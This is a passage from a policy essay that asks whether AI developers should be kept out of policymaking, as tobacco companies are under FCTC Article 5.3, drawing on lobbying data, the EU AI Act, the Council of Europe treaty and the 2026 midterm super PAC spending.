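WHO had a chance to extend the tobacco rule to other industries in May 2016, when the World Health Assembly adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors. The framework governs WHO's dealings with companies, NGOs, foundations and universities. Before WHO accepts an organisation's money or works with it on a project, staff check who funds and controls it and assess the risk. WHO automatically rejects tobacco and arms companies. It may engage with other companies whose activities harm health, but must exercise "particular caution". The passage requiring this caution does not name alcohol or food companies.

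The ban on arms companies shows that an international body can exclude an industry other than tobacco. But arms makers were easy to exclude because WHO has little reason to work with them, whereas it needs food companies to take salt and trans fats out of their products. The framework also binds only WHO, so a health ministry can invite a brewer to help write its alcohol strategy without breaching it.

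Groups such as the International Baby Food Action Network objected that the framework put companies and public-interest groups under the same general principles. Under it, international business associations can apply for "official relations", the status that lets NGOs attend WHO's governing meetings. U4 suggests the framework as a possible model for the climate talks because it combines transparency with broad participation. Governments that copied it would still have to decide whether oil companies belong with tobacco companies or in the group that calls for caution.

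### Alcohol and food

In 2011, governments explicitly distinguished tobacco from other products in a UN declaration on non-communicable diseases, such as cancer and diabetes. They recognised a "fundamental conflict of interest" between the tobacco industry and public health, but asked food companies to help, for instance by making healthier products.

Two years later, Rob Moodie and colleagues argued in the Lancet that tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food companies should be kept out of making policy on these diseases. Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, partly agreed, writing in the BMJ that the alcohol industry had no role in formulating alcohol policy. But in a 2010 global strategy, WHO's member states had already encouraged alcohol producers to reduce harm through self-regulation. In 2011, Britain invited drinks and food companies to make voluntary pledges under a "Responsibility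 Deal", and six health organisations refused to sign the alcohol part. Neither industry has faced a binding international rule like Article 5.3.

The closest equivalent to Article 5.3 in the food industry is a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes, which predates the tobacco treaty. The World Health Assembly adopted it in 1981, after a boycott of Nestlé that Infact had started. Under the code, companies should not advertise infant formula to the public or give free samples to mothers. It covers how they sell their products but does not restrict their contact with ministers.

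Alcohol is not as clearly harmful in normal use as tobacco is. WHO's 2010 strategy is about "harmful use", which implies that other use is harmless. WHO's European office weakened that distinction in 2023 by stating that no level of drinking is safe, but the risk to a light drinker is still much smaller than the risk to a smoker. There is also less documented deception by the alcohol industry, partly because no lawsuits have forced brewers to release their files on the scale of the tobacco cases.

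The food industry is harder still to exclude, because people have to eat and one company may sell both bottled water and soft drinks. Agriculture and trade ministries usually have more power over food than health ministries do. *Redressing the Corporate Cultivation of Consumption* (Friel, 2020) describes how food companies use this arrangement by staying in the same hotels as trade negotiators, hiring former officials, and joining public-private partnerships that let them influence which problems a government tackles and how. Coca-Cola alone spends about $4 billion a year on marketing, more than many poorer countries' public health budgets.

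Friel draws hope from the tobacco treaty and from the campaign for cheaper HIV medicines, in which activists allied with Indian makers of generic drugs against the patent holders. The HIV campaign may be the better model for food, because a campaign against sugary drinks could recruit companies that would gain from a sugar tax. A rule excluding the whole industry would make that difficult.

### Is tobacco exceptional?

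| Industry | Harm in normal use | Record of deception | Economic claim on the state | Ministries in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Severe | Extensive, from company files | Weak in most countries | Mainly health |
| Fossil fuels | Severe, mostly to other people | Extensive | Very strong | Energy, environment, finance |
| Alcohol | Rises with the amount | Some | Moderate | Several, including health |
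| Food | Depends on the product | Some | Strong | Agriculture, trade, health |

The case for treating tobacco as unique is that only tobacco combines all four features. Cigarettes kill up to half of the long-term smokers who do not quit, and no government needs them for anything except revenue. A health ministry can therefore aim for a country without tobacco and treat anyone working against that goal as an opponent, whereas no ministry wants a country without food. If governments applied the "irreconcilable conflict" principle to industries where it is only partly true, officials might also take it less seriously for tobacco.

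Jeff Collin, one of Ralston's co-authors, has criticised this view for years as "tobacco exceptionalism". If governments must keep only the tobacco industry at a distance, a brewer needs only to show that beer is not as bad as cigarettes to be treated as a partner. Yet a brewer loses money when heavy drinkers cut down, just as a cigarette company does when smokers quit. Other industries also use similar tactics, and some have shared owners with tobacco companies. Philip Morris's parent company owned the food maker Kraft until 2007.

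Collin's side has the better argument about conflicts of interest, but that does not mean every harmful industry needs the full tobacco rule. Ralston and colleagues distinguish the belief that an industry is fundamentally opposed to public health from the more general principle that policy needs protection from commercial interests. The principle does not depend on the belief. A government could keep soft-drink makers off the committee that sets a sugar tax, because the tax would cost them money, and still work with them to reduce the sugar in their drinks.

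## AI developers' part in policymaking today

AI developers (the companies that build and sell advanced AI models) lobby officials, fund election campaigns and comment on draft rules, much as tobacco companies have done. They also give governments technical information that officials would struggle to get elsewhere.

### When influence becomes capture

Critics often describe the industry's influence as regulatory capture, meaning that rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues apply the term only when industry influence on policymakers leads to a policy that goes against the public interest. This definition excludes bad rules that industry did not bring about, as well as lobbying for good rules. Wei and colleagues considered some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because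 companies understand their models better than regulators do.

Researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly about policy in the United States. None of the experts then worked for a company developing general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence policy, by shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider. For example, some worried that the companies' voluntary safety commitments would become the template for regulation. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in ten, and the selective release of information in nine.

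Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against their competitors. The experts gave these opinions almost three years ago, when the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose models. The interviews are also better evidence of which channels companies use than of which ones work.

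### A hundred news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories. The team based the list on earlier research, including work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, and on ten months of weekly meetings in which seven experts discussed news about AI regulation.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
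| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who take industry jobs or own shares in companies |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting technical standards without other interested groups |
| Evading the law | 6 | Ignoring laws, or retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Influence on knowledge and debate | 10 | Funding research, playing down risks, exaggerating what AI can do |

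The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection they had built themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports from a systematic search. Those reports were published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

They recorded 249 instances, and found none in 11 of the articles. The most common category was influence on knowledge and debate, followed by evading the law, which mostly meant breaking or stretching privacy, copyright, antitrust and labour laws. In 49 articles they found arguments that served to justify the industry's conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is needless red tape (15).

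The figure of 249 counts reported tactics, often several to an article, not policies that the industry captured. Many of these tactics would not be capture by Wei and colleagues' definition. For example, a company that trains a model on copyrighted books without permission may be breaking the law, but it has not influenced a regulator by doing so. The labelling also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

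The results also depended on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters reports, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The researchers had deliberately collected articles about capture, so the higher figures don't show how common these practices are. The Reuters figures are not much more reliable, because companies do most of their lobbying in private and a news agency can report only what it finds out.

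Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether any of the tactics changed a rule. They still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency, but a sample of news articles cannot establish that it is one. Their specific findings are more reliable. They identified ten prominent cases of people moving between public office and the industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of these, the official still had a stake in a company while in office.

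### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and 85% of them were hired by industry, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. That year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held were with industry. Like the counts of oil lobbyists at the climate talks, these figures measure access.

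The industry has since begun spending heavily on American elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that committees backed by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million. Cryptocurrency groups accounted for $170 million, leaving about $80 million for AI.

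*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of campaign finance records for The Intercept, gives the most detailed breakdown of AI-related campaign spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the figures. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. It and a rival network, Public First, spent a combined $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on one New York contest, for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost in June. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

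Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in the November general election lost, including their biggest bet, a candidate in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

That is a rival's verdict. A simpler explanation is that the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The super PACs had also risked little, since by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

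The money may still have affected legislators despite the losses. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them. The same could apply to AI, because a legislator who saw over $20 million spent on the Bores race might hesitate to sponsor an AI bill. Bores, however, told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

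### Who drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI between 2022 and 2024. Journalists and campaigners accused it of excluding NGOs from the drafting. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, for example, reported that the negotiators had excluded civil society "at the behest of the USA".

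The reports are right that NGOs had no seat in the drafting group, but they leave out that companies had none either. At a meeting in September 2022, the United States proposed a drafting group made up only of potential Parties to the treaty. According to the news outlet Euractiv, quoted by Statewatch, the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. The official record treats the proposal as a decision the negotiating committee took at that meeting. But both Euractiv and ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an account by a business group that took part, report that the committee had never formally approved the proposal, although the minutes presented it as approved.

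Whatever happened in September, the committee confirmed the rule in January 2023. AlgorithmWatch and several other NGOs had asked to join the drafting group or at least observe it silently. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), four member states were sympathetic to letting outsiders follow the drafting more closely, but the committee upheld its decision. ICC adds that the other countries agreed unanimously after Britain and the EU spoke in favor of keeping the rule.

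Outside the drafting group, companies and NGOs had much the same formal access. Both could attend the plenary meetings without a vote. Under the committee's working methods, a plenary came before and after each drafting session, and everyone there could comment and propose wording. Attendees were also supposed to receive the new draft within days, with reasons for the changes. Meta and Microsoft attended the January plenary, and both companies and NGOs had submitted comments on the first draft.

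Companies and NGOs gained access to the plenary in different ways. The committee considered NGOs' applications one at a time, and in January it heard four applicants and accepted them all. Companies could attend because they already had a partnership with the Council of Europe. According to the Council of Europe's *Digital Partnership*, 27 companies and business associations had joined, including Apple, Google and Meta. The organisation has since signed a separate cooperation agreement with Microsoft (Council of Europe, 2026). WHO's rules would forbid it from signing such an agreement with a cigarette company.

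The NGOs kept objecting, and in a joint statement of July 2023 published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), they complained that states were excluding them from informal as well as formal drafting meetings. The committee's chair reasonably answered that treaty negotiators commonly do some of their work in private and that outsiders could still comment on the results. But observers who see only the finished wording cannot tell which government asked for it. The tobacco campaigners would have found it very hard to produce their daily reports on who was arguing for what under these rules.

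The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. In January 2024 a US-led effort to limit its obligations to public bodies stalled the talks, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Canada, Japan, Israel and Britain supported the US. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly later regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. The Council of Europe adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign it that September.

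AI companies thus got lighter obligations than public bodies without having a seat in the drafting group, much as Japan Tobacco's positions reached the tobacco treaty through Japan's delegation. This does not prove that the AI companies were behind the American position, because a government may have its own reasons for not wanting a human rights treaty to regulate its companies. The closed drafting group cannot explain the result either, because the first draft, written before the group began work, already applied only to AI systems that public bodies operate.

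### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The companies' influence is easier to see in Brussels. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, after a long fight over whether to regulate general-purpose models at all. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies had tried to weaken the rules for these models by seeking a wider exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold of computing power for a model to count as advanced, so that fewer would.

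Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in the French developer Mistral and its adviser. He lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some of the requirements. Lobbyists also appealed to governments' wish to protect their national AI companies, and in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models.

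The industry won only part of this. The final act partly exempts open-source models, but it does regulate general-purpose models and puts further duties on the most powerful ones. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, concluded from documents it had obtained that years of pressure had reduced companies' safety obligations and won exceptions for some of their main products. Birhane and colleagues quote this conclusion without testing it. The documents are good evidence that companies applied pressure. It is harder to know what the act would have contained without that pressure, especially because three large governments wanted something similar.

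The act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they are complying. Independent experts led the drafting, while companies, academics and NGOs commented on successive versions. Critics cited by Birhane and colleagues argue that the code became weaker at each stage, until its human rights protections were optional. Companies had a more direct role than the tobacco guidelines would allow, since those guidelines advise governments to refuse codes drafted with the industry. Although companies had been consulted, Meta refused to sign the finished code in 2025.

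The lobbying continued after the act became law. According to reports that Birhane and colleagues cite, the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the act before it had taken full effect.

### What governments now need from developers

Health ministries can measure smoking, test cigarettes and count deaths without much help from Philip Morris. Governments need more help from AI developers to learn what the newest models can do, because the models exist only inside the companies until release.

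An American executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

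Officials can therefore put great pressure on the developers while depending on them for access. The public cannot easily judge who is influencing whom, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to the news site The Information.

The dependence became more obvious on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for quantum-resistant encryption, and both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the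 first half of 2027.

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the government had issued its own warning three days earlier, and that by 5 December officials and companies were coordinating their statements to calm fears about encryption. Officials could check some of the companies' claims. The security news site The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But the governments learnt of it because the companies chose to look for such weaknesses and report them.

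A ministry applying the tobacco guidelines' test would surely have found this contact "strictly necessary". The harder problem is that the companies mixed information with advocacy. In the same short statement, they supported the government's call for faster migration and cited a leading cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That view may well be true, but it is also an argument against restricting the companies' work. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a similar case, in which experts from a cryptocurrency exchange gave Congress useful information along with points that suited the company.

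### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Some developers are asking for regulation. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation for the leading AI companies in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include:

- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing
- evaluators working inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
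- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

The phrase has an older meaning that fits this accusation. In an economic theory dating back to George Stigler in 1971, established companies welcome strict rules because the rules keep out new competitors. Anthropic could benefit in this way if smaller rivals found the assessments and inspections harder to afford. A former congressional staffer also told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to bear the same cost.

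But the proposals would also bind Anthropic, and a government that could block its training runs would have a good deal of power over it. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that the classic theory applied to AI. One thought legal barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars. The other pointed out that the companies had not yet turned AI into a successful business, though that is no longer true.

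Sacks's charge is premature by Wei and colleagues' definition, because Congress has not adopted the plan and nobody can yet check whether the result would harm the public. But the charge does identify a real conflict of interest. A company that proposes rules for its own industry probably knows more than its critics about how to write them, and it also knows which ones it can accept. The same conflict exists when companies lobby against regulation, and Leading the Future was spending far more on that in the midterms than most critics could match.

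### Calls for separation

Birhane and colleagues come closest to asking for a tobacco-style rule. Their lessons for AI include two demands from the tobacco literature, for "appropriate separation between public and private interests" and for "binding rules for government-industry interactions". They also suggest "implementing declarations of conflict of interest in regulatory processes" and at scientific conferences and journals that deal with AI's effects on society.

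These demands stop short of exclusion. Rules for interactions assume that officials and companies will continue to meet, and a declaration of interest discloses a conflict without removing the person who has it. Birhane and colleagues also accept that regulators should listen to industry's concerns, as long as regulators put the public first. Wei and colleagues would rather strengthen other participants through more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research and better access for civil society, alongside stricter transparency and ethics rules.

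Other critics have focused on being heard themselves. In 2025 a coalition of American labour, consumer and technology groups published a "People's AI Action Plan" because it thought technology companies had written the government's plan. The NGOs in Strasbourg wanted seats in the drafting group, or at least permission to watch. The official report of the January 2023 meeting records no request from them that Meta and Microsoft leave the plenary.

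## Should AI developers be excluded, and could they be?

In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, published in Social Europe, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory called on the EU to restrict technology companies' lobbying, just as governments had "eventually excluded" tobacco companies from lobbying health officials. This overstates what Article 5.3 did. Tobacco companies can still make their case, but where governments follow the guidelines, the companies have no part in drafting or deciding policy. Excluding AI developers in the same sense would mean keeping them out of policymaking while still regulating them and hearing from them when necessary.

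### Do the reasons for the tobacco rule apply to AI?

The guidelines start from an "irreconcilable" conflict of interest. Tobacco companies have this conflict because tobacco policy aims to make people buy less of their product. AI policy has no such agreed aim. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, the experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but some experts named innovation or competitiveness, which developers want too.

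Whether a developer's interests conflict with the public's therefore depends on the rule. A cap on the size of training runs would directly cost the largest developers money, much as a smoking ban costs Philip Morris money. A duty to protect models from theft would also cost them money, but it would benefit them too. People who think nobody should build much more capable AI will see the conflict as being as complete as the one over cigarettes. A government that declared the conflict irreconcilable across all AI policy would be taking their side in a dispute about the purpose of that policy.

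The guidelines also rely on the fact that cigarettes kill people who use them as intended. Most uses of AI do no comparable harm. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expect large benefits in medicine, science and farming. They also warn that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm, though they acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely this is. Ordinary use can be harmful too. Vranken points to biased algorithms that falsely accused thousands of people of benefit fraud, and in the Netherlands drove some of them into debt and homelessness. But a government can stop using such an algorithm without giving up AI. The main worry about the most advanced models is a rare disaster, which makes nuclear power a closer comparison than tobacco.

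Tobacco and AI differ less in how much expertise exists outside the industry. A health ministry can buy cigarettes in a shop and test them, and according to ASH's *COP11 Day 4*, five centres around the world now carry out standardised tests of tobacco products. Outsiders also know a good deal about AI. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments to American federal agencies on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

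These results suggest that officials would not be badly informed if they relied less on companies. However, a citation count does not measure how useful the evidence is, and the sample covered businesses in general, not only AI developers. A developer's most valuable knowledge also concerns unreleased models, which outsiders cannot cite. Independent expertise on how AI affects people is therefore plentiful, but there is much less on what the next model will be able to do.

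Tobacco companies had private knowledge too. Greg Connolly, a campaigner from Massachusetts, told WHO's hearing in October 2000 that the industry had sued his organisation every time it tried to find out what was in cigarettes, according to Health-e's *Overwhelming call for global tobacco control*. Under Article 10 of the FCTC, governments must require manufacturers to disclose the contents to the authorities, and the companies did not get a share in policymaking in return.

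The evidence of deception is much weaker for AI, since nobody has an archive of developers' files comparable to the tobacco companies'. The publicly known conduct is also milder. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 people who wrote an article calling for science-based AI policy had not disclosed their ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. Vranken accuses companies of publicly asking for regulation while fiercely resisting it in private.

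Bommasani and colleagues used tobacco and oil companies as cautionary examples, but said they were not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives. They added that many developers had called for transparency and published safety frameworks, though it was too early to know whether they would live up to them. That is fair, but the tobacco files became public only after decades of deception, so a government that waits for equally strong evidence against AI companies may act very late. It does not need to wait, because a company can have a conflict of interest without having lied.

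Governments could give up cigarette makers and lose only revenue and some jobs, but they would find it harder to do without AI developers. Birhane and colleagues, who want much more protection from the AI industry, acknowledge that governments depend deeply on its infrastructure and are counting on AI for economic growth. Governments also rely on developers for warnings, as the December announcement about cryptography showed. But a government can buy a company's products and demand its information without letting it write the rules. Dependence is also a reason to keep some distance, since a ministry will hesitate to offend a supplier it cannot replace.

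### The case for exclusion

The main argument for excluding AI developers is the risk of regulatory capture. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an industry is more likely to capture its regulators when its technology changes quickly, it knows much more than they do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. AI developers meet all three conditions. On this view, a register of meetings would do little to correct the imbalance, and the government should keep the companies out of policymaking altogether.

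Refusing to meet with AI developers could leave a regulator who already knows too little knowing even less. Since the problem is partly ignorance, hiring engineers and compelling disclosure would probably help more.

A second argument concerns who sets the agenda, since a company that has defined the problem hardly needs to win the dispute over details. The political scientist Allison Stanger, cited in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), compares the leading developers to the East India Company, a private firm that gradually took over public functions. Stanger wants civil society to found an alternative without the industry or the universities it funds, because those universities have "not a conflict of interest but a conflict of position". If that is right, declarations of interest help little, because a professor who declares a grant still depends on it.

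But exclusion would not stop agenda-setting either. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 media articles on AI, which found that journalists quoted corporate figures far more than anyone else and that no one from civil society was among the 25 most quoted. A rule about who sits on government committees would not change whom journalists quote. Stanger's argument supports publicly funded research more than it supports a version of Article 5.3.

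The tobacco precedent is most useful for judging voluntary codes. Yew and Judge, whom Tran and colleagues cite, argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favour the companies. Defenders of such codes can reply that a voluntary promise is better than nothing when no law could pass, and that legislators can later make it binding. The guidelines are compatible with this reply. Recommendation 3.3 rejects an industry code that is "offered as a substitute" for enforceable measures. A government could apply the same test to AI by accepting developers' promises but refusing to drop a bill in exchange.

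### The case against exclusion

Like Wei and colleagues, Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to use the industry's expertise, and they recommend having independent people verify it. Regulators do need what developers know, but one of the California report's own examples shows why inviting developers to share it is not enough. Oil companies' internal research had predicted climate change, but the companies did not volunteer it when it would have helped policymakers. A legal duty to hand over such research would have helped more than giving the companies a seat on a committee.

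Supporters of AI also point to its benefits, which no regulator should ignore. Regulators can learn about these from users, not only from developers. A hospital that uses a model to read scans can explain what it would lose under a strict rule, and it has less reason to exaggerate than the company that sells the model.

General support for regulation is weak evidence of what a company will do when it sees a draft. This matters when deciding whether to exclude developers who are asking for regulation, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, even though excluding them may seem perverse. At WHO's hearing on the tobacco treaty in October 2000, an executive of Philip Morris Europe agreed that smoking was addictive and caused disease, and the company said it favoured global regulation, according to an Associated Press report carried by News On 6 (2000). Meanwhile, Philip Morris was looking for third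 parties to oppose the treaty more aggressively.

Amodei's proposals are much more specific than Philip Morris's statement, and they would bind Anthropic too. They deserve to be considered on their merits, but because Amodei published them, officials can do that without including Anthropic in the drafting. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that companies can also allege "capture" to avoid regulation, and recommends equal scepticism toward both kinds of lobbying. Barring all developers from drafting, including Anthropic's opponents, would save officials from having to guess who is sincere.

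Rivalry between states is a more practical objection, because it makes exclusion harder to achieve, though not less desirable. Cédric O, Airbus's chair René Obermann and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg helped to start an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". This is an argument about how demanding the rules should be, and a government could write lenient rules while keeping companies out of the drafting. But officials who see a domestic developer as a strategic asset will treat it as a partner regardless of the guidelines, as finance ministries often do with cigarette makers.

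Excluding only developers could also tilt policy towards other interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many other professionals, who might capture a regulator. Tobacco control has no real equivalent, because hardly anyone makes a living from persuading people not to smoke. The objection is sound, and the remedy is to apply the same conflict-of-interest rules to everyone with money at stake. For example, neither OpenAI nor a newspaper publisher should draft the copyright rules for AI training.

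Tobacco companies and their sympathisers made a broader complaint about fairness. Paul Adams, then BAT's chief executive, said the guidelines could "vilify and marginalise" legitimate businesses that pay taxes. Gregory Jacob, whose 2018 article had support from the libertarian Reason Foundation, criticised the treaty's "secrecy and exclusion" (Jacob). The objection to secrecy is stronger, because an excluded company can at least criticise a government's drafts and evidence in public if they are published. In the presentation for WHO, Stella Bialous quoted Philip Morris International as saying that it supports Article 5.3, but that the duty to protect policy from vested interests is "not unique to tobacco". This is also a fairly good argument for excluding other industries, though PMI presumably did not intend it as one.

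### The eight recommendations applied to AI

A government could exclude AI developers only partly, because the WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* contain separate measures that it could adopt one at a time. The table adapts each of the guidelines' eight recommendations to AI developers.

| Tobacco recommendation | Version for AI | Could it apply now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
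| 1. Raise awareness of harm and interference | Teach officials how developers lobby, including through groups they fund | Yes | The harms differ by use, so no message is as simple as "smoking kills" |
| 2. Limit contact and make it transparent | Publish meetings about AI rules, with the papers companies hand over | Publication yes, strict limits only in part | Regulators need frequent technical contact, some of it secret for security reasons |
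| 3. Reject partnerships and unenforceable agreements | Accept no voluntary code in place of a law, and no draft law from a developer | In part | Some government access to unreleased models is itself voluntary |
| 4. Avoid conflicts of interest | Make officials sell their shares in developers, and keep developers' staff off committees that decide rules | Yes | Few specialists have no ties to the industry |
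| 5. Require accurate information | Require reports on training runs, safety tests and accidents, with penalties for false ones | Yes, with a new law | Trade secrets, and regulators' limited ability to check |
| 6. "Denormalize" socially responsible activities | Stop regulators from accepting free tools, training or grants from developers | For regulators, yes; for the whole public sector, no | Schools and hospitals may benefit from the gifts |
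| 7. Give no preferential treatment | Give developers no special tax breaks or subsidies | Unlikely | Governments compete to attract data centres |
| 8. Treat state-owned companies like the rest | Apply the same rules to state-backed developers, and separate their managers from safety regulators | In principle | National security, and governments' wish to see their own developers win |

Measures that would be good practice in any industry are the easiest to adopt. Recommendations 6 and 7 make sense only if a government wants the industry to shrink, and hardly any government wants that for AI.

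Disclosure takes little effort but is often missing. Organisations had to declare industry links when they answered the health department's consultation on Britain's bill to ban tobacco sales to the next generation, but not when they sent evidence on the bill to Parliament. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* found that 31 of the 56 submissions to Parliament came from organisations with known links to the tobacco or nicotine industries. Legislators should be able to see whether a developer paid for a submission on AI so that they know where to be careful, even though disclosure will not make the submission more accurate.

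Bans on funding go further, and their value depends on who receives the money. A government can forbid its own regulators to take grants from developers. Political money is harder to ban, at least in the United States, where the Supreme Court protects independent political spending, so disclosure is the realistic option for super PACs. Banning companies from funding university research would do harm unless public funds replaced the money, because the companies also control much of the computing power and data that researchers need.

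An AI regulator could sensibly be stricter than the tobacco guidelines about officials who leave for the industry, for instance by barring senior officials, for a year or two after they leave, from working for a company they regulated. A much longer ban might deter engineers from joining the regulator. People who come from the industry bring knowledge that the regulator needs, so it should hire them but make them sell their shares and keep them away from decisions about their former employer.

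### Who would count as an AI developer?

Governments have widened the tobacco treaty's narrow definition of the industry. The Norwegian government's *Who is the tobacco industry?* includes growers, trade associations and lobbyists, and warns against think tanks, lawyers, researchers and foundations that further the industry's interests. For AI, Birhane and colleagues define "Big AI" as the handful of companies that develop large-scale AI and deploy it widely. Their list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, but also Amazon, Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia. Excluding only the makers of the most advanced models would require a narrower list.

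Cloud companies rent out the computers that others use to train models. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they gain when those developers grow, and both also build their own models. A smaller cloud company without such investments may still lose business if a law limits training. It should stay out of drafting that law, but the regulator may need its records to find out who is training which models.

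Open-weight developers publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run it. Some are large companies and others are university groups that earn nothing from their models. Excluding all of them would shut out doctoral students as well as Meta, but if they were all exempt, Meta could publish one model's weights and claim the exemption. A better test is whether developers stand to make or lose money from the policy under discussion, rather than how they release their models.

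State-backed developers are harder to exclude, because a government cannot keep itself out of its own decisions. But it can separate the ministry that finances a national AI company from the agency that regulates it, as the tobacco guidelines advise for state cigarette makers. Japan's conduct at the treaty talks suggests that the financing ministry may still prevail over the regulator.

The definition could easily become too wide when applied to academics. Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Birhane and colleagues describe scholars who draw a company salary while publishing under their university's name, and they note that technology companies sponsor the main conferences on AI's social harms. A scholar with a current salary or shares has a much stronger personal interest in the company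 than one who once got free computing time from it. Treating them alike would repeat the mistake in the COP's criteria for observers, which set no minimum amount and no time limit. It could also leave the regulator with very few advisers who understand the technology.

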